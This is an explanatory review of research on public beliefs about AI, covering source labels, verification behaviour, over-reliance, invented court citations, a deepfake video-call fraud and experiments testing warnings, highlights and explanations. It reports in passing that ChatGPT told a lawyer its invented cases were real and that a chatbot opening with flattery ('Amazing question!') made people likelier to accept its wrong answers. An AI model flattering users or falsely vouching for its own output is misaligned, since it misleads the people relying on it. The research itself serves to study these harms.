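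But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked about accuracy and found no drop. Their label described "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", while the British one named only ChatGPT, and the word "expert" may have prevented a drop. Their participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, where many people know AI text well. In the British experiment, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

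People also read more into a label than is written on it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* cites an experiment in which people rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi, who ran the experiment, think participants assumed that AI had produced the headlines with no human supervision. That assumption is false for the many newsrooms where editors check AI drafts.

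The effect of an AI label also depends on the subject. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence only if someone took it, so learning that AI made it removes the reason to believe it. An argument for paying student-athletes is just as good or bad with the label as without it. Health messages fall somewhere between, because most readers can't check medical claims and have to rely on the source. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) found in an experiment with 1,500 people that announcing AI authorship at the start made a public health message less credible and that people retained 17% less of its information. When people learned of the AI use only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially.

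How people treat a text also depends on the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Believing that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in the host only when they thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect. Someone who thinks every profile comes from AI has no reason to distrust one more than another. Labels can also mislead people about unlabeled items. When only some posts carry warnings, people find the rest more credible, even after researchers explain how the labeling works.

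The Chinese experiment showed each person labeled and unlabeled posts together, while Gallegos and colleagues showed each person a single message, which may explain some of the difference between their results. The Chinese researchers point instead to their country's more favorable attitudes to AI. Nobody has tested the same posts with the same label in both countries, so we can't separate the effect of culture from the effects of the subject, the wording and showing labeled and unlabeled posts together. All three experiments took place in 2024, and the British result suggests the penalty will shrink as people get used to AI.

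### Following the chatbot or overruling it

Reliance means acting on an AI system's answer. Over-reliance is following wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. In ordinary life people can check a chatbot against a search engine, so Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people both in *The Decision to Verify*. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. People could click a button to open a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

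One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, which hunted in Nepal and northern India in the 19th century. The chatbot's answer was a mosquito.

Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. On every one of the six questions, the same 82 people opened at least one website that wasn't an AI tool, and 63 people never did. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. For those who did check, visiting more of these websites did not improve accuracy, perhaps because many stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot.

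The table shows how the odds of choosing the right answer changed with an increase of one standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the average.

| Increase in | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 72% higher | 31% lower |
| Feeling familiar with the subject | 42% higher | 36% lower |
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | 79% lower | 148% higher |
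| Knowledge of chatbots and AI terms | No reliable difference | 51% higher |

Trust helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot avoided many of its mistakes but also rejected many of its correct answers, and they did slightly worse overall. This suggests that underestimating AI hurt their performance, but participants rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have rejected the chatbot's answer first and then decided that the question was too hard for it.

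Knowing more about AI did not make people check more often, but it did help them when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who know more about AI are better at weighing what they find.

The chatbot's manner also had some influence. For half the participants, it began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When this version was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high as for the neutral version. The manner's effect on their accuracy was not statistically reliable.

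Checking everything was sensible in this experiment because the chatbot was wrong half the time. Yazan and colleagues had trouble finding questions hard enough to make that error rate realistic. They had planned to use questions that earlier models had failed, but current models answered most of them correctly, so they wrote five of the six questions themselves. Many people left the study when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may be unusual.

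Other people may miss errors because they are used to relying on AI. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) tested this with hospital discharge instructions in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*. The participants were 338 students in the first experiment and 563 paid online workers in the second. They saw the original instructions beside a GPT-4o version that was either accurate or contained deliberate errors in critical medical details, and then rated their trust in the AI. They had also answered questions about how much they depended on AI.

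In the second experiment, participants with average dependency trusted the accurate version 0.20 points more than the inaccurate one on a five-point scale. Each extra point of dependency reduced this gap by 0.46 points, so it disappeared at less than half a point above average. The first experiment showed the same pattern. Putting the altered passages in bold did not help, even though the correct text was beside them.

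The researchers did not assign anyone to depend on AI, so the link is only a correlation. The trust ratings also included statements such as "I trust AI tools", which an enthusiast will agree with whatever the instructions say. Someone who hurriedly agreed with everything would also show high dependency, high trust and no reaction to errors. Fewer than 2% gave the same answer to every question on a scale, so this is less likely, but milder carelessness is still possible.

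### Distrusting AI and using it anyway

Polls regularly find that Americans distrust AI, but that doesn't mean they use it carefully. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports on a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 American adults in late May 2026. Only 16% trusted AI "a lot" to provide accurate information. About a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere, and 28% had asked a chatbot about a symptom or medication.

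This may not be the paradox the organizers call it. A person who trusts AI only somewhat can reasonably follow its advice on removing a stain. The published results don't show which answers people acted on, so the quarter who didn't check and the 28% who asked about their health may be largely different people.

Adults who use AI several times a day are 18% of all adults but roughly two in five of those who have acted on an unchecked answer. Among these heavy users, 58% have done so. Even so, 34% of daily users said they always check, compared with 15% of adults overall. Someone who asks ten questions a day can check nearly every answer and still act on an unchecked one within a week.

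The organizers also say that fewer than a third of users consistently check, citing 15% who always do and another 18% who do most of the time. Those figures appear to be shares of all adults, a third of whom have never used a chatbot. If so, about half of users say they check always or most of the time. People may remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't.

### Invented cases in court

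Courts have the best public record of people acting on AI answers they didn't check. *AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions about invented material, usually citations of cases that don't exist. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, in which a lawyer had submitted ten cases invented by ChatGPT.

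That lawyer's mistake came from the database misconception described in the surveys. He told the court that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and had not realized it could make cases up. With his client's lawsuit at stake, he had even asked it whether the cases were real, and it said they were.

Willison (2025) had expected the story to put other lawyers off making the same mistake. By late May 2025, Charlotin had found 116 cases in 12 countries. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 that December. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to a review by the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

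The count tripled in less than ten months, but it doesn't measure how often filings contain invented cases. It includes only the decisions Charlotin found in which a court had noticed the problem, and nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Some of those decisions involve people who represented themselves and may never have heard of the earlier scandals.

Willison suspects that lawyers keep returning to chatbots because finding precedents takes so long. Some may also think that specialist products are safe. A lawyer who knows that ChatGPT invents cases might reasonably, but wrongly, expect that a tool connected to a real legal database does not. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools produced false or unsupported material 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieved documents before answering.

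### A fake that looked real

Fraudsters benefit when people think a fake would be easy to spot. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call on which the finance chief and several colleagues looked and sounded as expected. The employee sent the fraudsters about 200 million Hong Kong dollars (US$25 million). Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake.

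The employee distrusted the written message until seeing familiar faces on the video call. That would make sense if the employee assumed that criminals could forge an email but not a meeting, though the public accounts don't record what the employee believed about AI. The order from a senior manager and the demand for secrecy may have mattered as much as the faces, since both tricks worked long before anyone could fake a video call.

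### Real evidence dismissed as fake

People can also wrongly dismiss real evidence as AI-made. As the public learns how good fakes have become, a person caught on a genuine recording can more easily claim it is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit to dishonest people the "liar's dividend".

A presidential candidate and a large company have both tried, without success, to cast doubt on real evidence by suggesting it was made with AI. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had been used to invent the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit, although many people there had photographed and filmed it. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers argued, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge rejected the argument.

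Experiments suggest that politicians can win back some support by falsely calling a true story about a scandal misinformation. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this on more than 15,000 American adults. The false claim helped when participants read about the scandal, but not when they saw it on video. Video may have become less convincing since then, as good fakes have become common.

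The headline experiment by Altay and Gilardi gives more direct evidence about AI. People rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, even when the headlines were true and written by a person. A false accusation of AI use could presumably have the same effect as a false label. In the British experiment, however, a label on one article did not make readers more worried about misinformation in general, so one suspected fake may not make people doubt everything.

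Unlike the other harms, this one can begin with a correct belief. AI can make convincing pictures and recordings, and knowing this helps protect people against fraud like the one at Arup. People go wrong when they treat the possibility of a fake as evidence that a particular recording is fake. It is better to check whether other evidence supports the recording, such as the photographs that other people took in Detroit.

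### Mistaken belief or convenience

A person who follows a chatbot's wrong answer may believe that chatbots don't make mistakes, or may know that they do but be in a hurry, and an observer can't tell which from the behavior alone.

Suppose that checking an answer takes *C* minutes, the answer is wrong with probability *q*, and acting on a wrong answer wastes *L* minutes. Checking is worthwhile when *qL* is greater than *C*. If checking takes five minutes and one answer in ten is wrong, it is worthwhile whenever a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes. Someone who thinks that only one answer in a hundred is wrong will not check unless a mistake would waste more than 500 minutes. They will therefore skip worthwhile checks when a mistake would waste between 50 and 500 minutes, but outside that range they will make the same decision as a well-informed person.

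Looking up a court case takes a few minutes, and filing one that an AI invented can bring a fine and public embarrassment, so skipping the check is hard to justify as a way to save time. A lawyer who skips it must be underestimating the risk of an error or of getting caught, or not weighing the risks at all. We can tell which only in cases like *Mata v. Avianca*, where someone explained what they had believed.

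The label experiments give the clearest evidence that a belief changes people's reactions, because researchers randomly chose what to tell each person about the author. They show that believing AI wrote something can lower people's ratings of its accuracy and their trust in whoever published it. Neither these experiments nor the studies of reliance changed what people believed about how often AI is wrong. Yazan and colleagues measured the trust participants already had, and Ahmed and colleagues measured existing dependency.

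Convenience was probably not the only influence in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, since the search results were one click away and participants earned a bonus for correct answers. But the bonus was only ten pence a question, so participants who wanted to finish quickly had little reason to read several websites.

Some people rely on AI without trusting it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who had stopped evaluating what AI gave them. Only some of those who relied on it also trusted it. They described feeling ashamed of their reliance and frustrated when the AI was confidently wrong, but they turned to it even more when they got stuck. Correcting their beliefs about its accuracy would probably change little, since many already knew it made mistakes.

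An experiment could separate the two causes by independently telling some participants how often the chatbot is wrong and paying some much more for accuracy, then seeing which change made people check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) covers part of this question. It found that wrong advice from AI made people less willing to admit that they didn't know an answer, even when they had a financial reason to be accurate. Haste alone can't easily explain that, but a false belief about AI may not be the reason either, because having an answer in front of them may make it harder for people to say that they have none.

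## Whether warnings and capability disclosures correct the beliefs

If people skip checks because they misjudge how often AI is wrong, the obvious remedy is to tell them. A capability disclosure, unlike a source label, is a statement to users of what an AI system does well or badly. Disclosures range from one sentence under a chat window to long technical reports, so the work left to the reader varies widely.

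| Kind of disclosure | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | Decide which answers to doubt |
| Accuracy figure | "20% of its recommendations are wrong" | Turn an average into a judgment about one answer |
| Known weaknesses | A notice that blurred photos can mislead a skin-cancer program | Notice when the current case is of that kind |
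| Signal on one answer | Red highlighting on doubtful words | Check the marked part without assuming that the rest is right |
| Explanation | The steps that lead to a solution | Judge whether the reasoning holds up |
| Developer's report | Test results for a new model | Find the relevant test and decide whether it resembles the task |

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and universities offer to the public. They concluded that general warnings are among the easiest disclosures for an organization to add but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies had tested it. Most of the studies used quizzes, search tasks or simulated advice, not a real organization's chatbot.

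### How researchers score reliance

A warning that led people to reject every answer would end over-reliance, but it would also make the AI useless. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) therefore counts both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice as mistakes. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and answer again. The researchers exclude cases where the advice matches the first answer, because these don't show whether the participant relied on the AI. They sort the rest into four groups.

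| | Advice would improve the answer | Advice would not improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the advice | Right decision (*a*) | Over-reliance (*b*) |
| Person keeps their own answer | Under-reliance (*c*) | Right decision (*d*) |

The share of helpful advice that people follow is *a*/(*a* + *c*), and the share of unhelpful advice that they resist is *d*/(*b* + *d*). The appropriate reliance ratio is the share of helpful advice they follow divided by the share of unhelpful advice they follow, *b*/(*b* + *d*). A ratio of 1 means that people follow helpful and unhelpful advice equally often, so they can't tell the two apart.

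A high ratio doesn't always mean that someone uses AI well. A cautious person who follows 10% of helpful advice and 5% of unhelpful advice has a ratio of 2, while a trusting person who follows 90% and 50% has a ratio of 1.8. If half the advice is helpful, the cautious person makes the right decision about 53% of the time and the trusting person 70%.

### Logic questions and jars of beans

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online and divided them into four groups. Everyone answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, and could earn a small bonus for good answers each time. The researchers made the advice right half the time on the logic questions.

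One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For the third group, the researchers highlighted words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, using pink below about 61% and red below about 37%. The fourth group had to work out the recommendation, because the advice argued for an answer without naming it or left out the last step of a calculation.

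| Advice on the logic questions | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice resisted | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a warning | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

All three measures helped people resist bad advice. But people who saw highlighting or an implied answer also appeared to follow less of the good advice, so part of the benefit came from taking less advice overall. Only the warning raised the ratio by more than chance would easily explain.

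Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI's advice is helpful. Suppose 90% of the advice were helpful and people followed and resisted it at the same rates as in the experiment. When the advice conflicted with their own answer, people would decide correctly about 64% of the time with plain advice, but only 53% with highlighting. At these rates, highlighting beats plain advice only when less than about 56% of the advice is helpful. An intervention can therefore look useful in an experiment where the AI is wrong half the time, but do harm in a product where the AI is usually right.

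For the jars, Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the advice. This weight of advice is (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate), so someone who guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of 0.5. They tried three definitions of reliance, from any movement toward the advice to adopting it almost completely, and no intervention reliably improved the ratio under any of them. When any movement counted as reliance, the group that had to finish the calculation followed 67% of the helpful advice, compared with 91% for the group given plain advice. Some people who had to finish the calculation may have thought it wasn't worth the effort.

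The warning's effect on the logic questions is therefore the only reliable improvement among 12 comparisons of the ratio, and it only narrowly passed the usual statistical test. With that many comparisons, one can easily pass by luck. The setting was also odd for a reminder to verify, because the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, which left them able only to think again.

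Across all groups, people's confidence on the logic questions rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. The warning group did better when following advice, as their confidence rose less if the advice was wrong. On the jars, only the group with the unfinished calculation gained more confidence from right decisions than from wrong ones. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, but did not make them better at deciding when to use it.

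### General warnings

Other trials of general warnings have had weaker results. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students used ChatGPT to reach a diagnosis. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often they took its advice. Spearing and colleagues found that a message saying AI is an unreliable source lowered people's trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims that AI had generated.

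Blanchard and colleagues also describe the experiment with logic questions and jars as direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. This reading is strange because the plain warning was the only intervention that improved behavior, though on just one task. Their review's table lists the experiment as a study of reliance, not of skepticism.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) is the weakest of these studies. It asked 52 mostly well-educated people how much a disclaimer influenced them, and the disclaimer's position made no reliable difference to their ratings. But they gave nearly the same ratings when there was no disclaimer at all.

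The best evidence for warnings comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants imagined that they were doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. An AI recommended a diagnosis for 60 pictures. It was always wrong about one kind of picture, which had a 60:40 split between the colors, and right about all the others. The researchers then told participants that the AI was switched off and gave them 25 more pictures to diagnose alone.

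Two of the experiments tested a short message that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

| | Warned | Not warned | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, with AI advice | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| First test, after the AI was off | 14% | 28% | Not tested |
| Repeat, with AI advice | 32% | 35% | 4% |
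| Repeat, after the AI was off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

In the first test, with 198 people, the warning cut these errors by almost half. In the repeat, with 243 people, it made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. People who never had the AI's advice rarely made these errors, so the advice was leading people into errors they would have avoided alone.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried into their own later decisions. In the repeat experiment, unwarned people differed reliably from those who never had the AI, while warned people did not. But the difference between warned and unwarned people, 15% against 24%, was not reliable. The warning probably helped somewhat, though the repeat experiment alone can't establish that.

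The only one of these trials with older people had a similar weakness. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over screenshots of a chatbot's answers about travel and sleep. Half the participants also saw buttons with names such as "authoritative source A" and a short panel with advice to check important information. These people said they were more likely to check the answer (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale), but were no less willing to follow it. More of them opened a panel of source information, 42% against 27%, though this difference could be due to chance.

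The intention to check is weak evidence because the panel recommended authoritative sources and professional advice, and the questions that followed asked whether people preferred such sources and would consult professionals. Participants may have just agreed with what they had read. The buttons also did not lead to real sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that a design that only hints that answers are based on sources may falsely reassure people. The trial can't show whether that happened, because everyone who saw the buttons also saw the panel.

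### Accuracy figures

Before testing the general message, Vicente and Matute tested precise figures on 175 students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. While the AI was giving advice, the groups misdiagnosed 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the pictures it got wrong. Only the gap between the "20% wrong" group and the group without a figure was reliable, and only in the second half of the advice phase. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the error rate over the accuracy rate, but the results for the two wordings did not differ reliably. They cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which both wordings made people less willing to accept an AI's recommendations than giving no figure did, and neither wording worked better.

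The figures did not make students worse at diagnosing the other pictures, where the AI was right. But students could diagnose nearly all of those correctly without help, so a figure that discouraged them from relying on the AI could do little harm. People who answered the LSAT questions needed help much more, since only 36% of their first answers were right.

Unlike most trials, this experiment also measured belief. After the task, Vicente and Matute asked participants how often the AI had been wrong. The true rate was 16.7%.

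| What students had read | Average estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 27.3% |
| 80% correct | 35.0% |
| No figure | 22.3% |

Students without a figure gave the most accurate estimates, yet they followed the AI's wrong advice most often. Both figures seem to have made people's beliefs less accurate, though estimates in the "80% correct" group varied widely, so some of those students may have misread the question. Someone can know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still follow its wrong advice. An average error rate does not help much in judging a single picture, and none of the messages included the useful fact that the AI always failed on one kind of picture.

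### Known weaknesses

A description of where an AI fails should be more useful than its average performance. Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions on three kinds of task in 2023. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people find errors and decide when to rely on the AI. This is the most encouraging result in the review, but the approach requires someone to know the weaknesses in advance. Developers can list them for a program that does one job, but a general chatbot can fail in far more ways.

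Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had less success with 418 British adults. Each person saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Beforehand, some people saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

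That group understood the message, but the message had only a small effect. The group rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples. Its general trust in the system did not differ from theirs after the researchers accounted for how much each person already tended to trust AI. Ratings also did not become more accurate over the 15 pictures, which is unsurprising because the researchers never told participants whether a prediction was right.

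Ventura and colleagues conclude that the pictures people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read. This is partly because they measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance on that person's set of pictures. Performance differed between sets, so the sets would explain much of the variation in calibration even if everyone gave identical trust ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the introduction explained nearly as much of the variation (5.4%) as the set of pictures (6.4%).

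### Signals on a single answer

Readers can't check everything, so it should help to show them which part of an answer to check, but it is difficult to produce a signal that means what they think it means. The highlighting on the logic questions marked words that GPT-4o had given a low probability. A word can have a low probability because the fact is doubtful or because several other words would have done just as well. Bo and colleagues told participants that the colors meant uncertainty but didn't explain how they had calculated it. They note that highlighting had reduced over-reliance in an earlier experiment on searching for information, where readers can look up a highlighted figure, whereas a logic argument has nothing to look up.

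Researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlights in more realistic work. According to Fortune (2024), 140 Accenture research professionals had 70 hours to write two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes three versions of that output. One had no highlights, another marked likely errors and omissions, and the third also marked passages likely to be correct. According to MIT Sloan, people who saw only the likely errors and omissions marked caught more problems without taking much longer, and the researchers judged that version the best balance of accuracy and speed.

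These professionals had days to look things up, which may explain why highlights helped them but not the people answering logic questions. Fortune describes the highlighting tool as hypothetical, so the test shows how people respond to highlights, not whether software can put them in the right places. According to MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?*, Renée Richardson Gosline, who ran the test with the Accenture team, thinks people fixate on AI text even when they know it may contain errors. If so, knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough, and a prompt at the right moment may matter more.

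Some products could show how confident the model is in each answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judge answers better when the wording matches the model's internal confidence. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an earlier study of a different kind of AI in which confidence scores adjusted people's trust without improving their decisions. People who see ten answers marked as 80% likely can expect about two to be wrong, but they still don't know which.

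### Explanations

People often can't check the reasoning in an AI's explanation, and take the fact that it gave one as a reason to believe the answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response linked to sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Those who saw explanations also rated the responses more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions.

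Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates eight questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 each also saw either an argument for the answer, the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes while working toward an answer), a summary of that trace, or arguments both for and against the answer.

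| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups. The researchers suggest this is because people with little subject knowledge could not judge an answer without an explanation. The table supports the narrower claim that an argument for the answer mostly made people accept more answers, right or wrong.

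Only explanations that gave arguments both for and against an answer clearly raised acceptance of right answers and also lowered acceptance of wrong ones by more than a few points. This is promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall in their acceptance from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. When they rated a reasoning trace as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right in 56% of their judgments. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right in 67%.

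### Reports that developers publish

AI companies also publish long documents about their models. Ventura and colleagues mention an early proposal, Model Cards, to standardize how developers describe a model's purpose, test results and limitations. These documents can contain facts that would correct an outdated belief, such as OpenAI's error rates for GPT-5. But a reader had to find those figures and notice that the lowest one applied only to the "thinking" mode.

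None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed tested whether reading such a report changes what ordinary users believe. Even a careful reader could draw the wrong conclusion, because a model's test score doesn't measure how well people do when using it. In one of the reviewed studies, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or their usual sources. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources.

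### Telling people that AI is better than they think

Nearly all these disclosures are about AI's faults. In the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list, none of the interventions was designed to tell people that an AI was more capable than they believed. Yet people also lose out by underestimating AI. On the logic questions, the group with plain advice rejected 34% of the advice that would have improved their answers.

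The "80% correct" message comes closest to a test of favorable disclosures. Students who read it did not follow the AI's wrong advice more often than students who read no figure. They seem to have taken it partly as a warning, since they gave the highest estimates of the AI's error rate. The experiment can't show whether favorable disclosures make people use AI where it would help, because the students hardly needed help.

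Claims that AI is very capable mostly reach people from the companies selling it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organization may post a warning about a chatbot while advertising it as reliable, which could cancel the warning's effect. Some of the advertising is false. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence.

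A fair trial would choose a task that people wrongly think AI can't do and show half the participants AI's measured results on it. It would then test whether they use AI more for that task without also trusting it more on tasks where it is weak. People often assume an AI that is good at one task is good at others, so seeing strong results in mathematics might lead them to trust it too much on tax rules.

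### Beliefs, lasting effects and the next model

Trials of disclosures usually record what people do with an AI's answer, and researchers infer their beliefs from that. Of the 18 studies Blanchard and colleagues counted, all examined reliance, six examined checking and only two examined skepticism. But reliance can fall because people learned something about AI, because the screen became tiresome to use, or because they guessed the experiment's purpose. Spearing and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which people's opinions of AI changed but their susceptibility to its false claims did not.

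Most of the trials were also too short to show whether a lesson lasts. The typical participant spent under ten minutes on the logic questions and jars, and those in the repeat of the Deusto test took about 13 minutes. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed warning to lose its effect as people get used to it, and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely. Blanchard and colleagues see the steady flow of invented cases into courts as a sign that general warnings don't work in ordinary life. That is plausible, but court records don't include the lawyers who read a warning and checked their citations.

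What people learn about one model may also be wrong about the next. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct the moves of a simple game-playing program and then judge whether the updated version was better. People tended to assume it was, even though they had been told that updates can make a program worse. They judged more accurately after watching the old and new versions play side by side in a situation chosen to show the difference. People may be especially likely to trust an update based on their own corrections, and a chatbot's abilities are much harder to show in one example. But an AI company could do something similar by showing users how the old and new models answer the same questions, including some that the new model gets wrong.

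An accuracy figure also needs updating. Anyone who judged GPT-5's thinking mode by GPT-4o's error rate, for example, would have been far too pessimistic.

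## Whether practice, feedback and teaching correct the beliefs

Experience can correct people's beliefs about AI without a company having to keep its figures up to date, but only if people find out when they were wrong. A reader who mistakes an AI text for a human one rarely finds out.

### Practice with the answers revealed

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, researchers at Charles University in Prague tested what happens when readers find out whether they guessed correctly. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts of many kinds, including fiction, blogs and speech, and asked it to continue each one in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of each continuation with a passage of similar length from the original.

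In early 2025, 254 native speakers, mostly students and graduates, each judged 17 of these pairs. They chose the passage they found easier to read and the one they thought a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One randomly chosen group saw the right answer after every pair, and the other saw only a total score at the end.

| | Answer shown after each pair | Score shown only at the end |
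|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Answers given with the highest confidence | Mostly right | More often wrong than right |

In the group that saw the answers, the odds of a correct choice rose by about 5% with each pair, so they more than doubled over the session. The other group didn't improve. Several people in it were wrong on most pairs, probably because they followed a mistaken rule and never learned that it was wrong.

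Feedback did not change how confident people were on average, but it removed a pattern seen without feedback, in which the surer people were, the more often they were wrong. The researchers also report that confident answers in the feedback group were more likely to be right, though this link narrowly missed statistical significance in their full analysis.

People began with mistaken ideas about how AI writes. They tended to assume that a person had written whichever passage was easier to read, but they found the AI passage easier about 70% of the time. Without feedback, the odds of a correct choice were nearly eight times higher when participants found the human passage easier. With feedback, the odds were about three times higher, so the assumption weakened but didn't go away.

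People without feedback also seemed to expect AI to write like a scientific or administrative document, and did better when the AI passage was written that way. Style made almost no difference to how well the group that saw the answers did. The researchers inferred these expectations from the pairs people got right, rather than asking about them.

The AI passages may have been unusually easy to learn to recognize. The researchers set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, which can make writing repetitive. In one passage, where a mushroom expert introduces himself, four sentences in a row begin with "I love".

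### Why earlier training achieved less

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues trained 1,170 online workers in the United States to recognize text by GPT-3, which was then a new model. Some workers read tips that told them to watch for repetition and false facts and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Others practised on three texts, or three pairs of texts, and saw the answer and an explanation each time. Each worker then judged five stories, news articles or recipes.

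| Training | Correct answers | Answers marked "definitely" human or AI |
|---|---|---|
| None (an earlier group) | 50% | 50% |
| Written tips | 52% | 49% |
| Three single texts with answers | 55% | 65% |
| Three pairs with answers | 53% | 53% |

Only the practice on single texts produced a reliable improvement, but the gain was not reliable for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The practice also raised people's certainty much more than their accuracy. Dibia still reports that training achieves about 55% accuracy, but the Czech readers did better.

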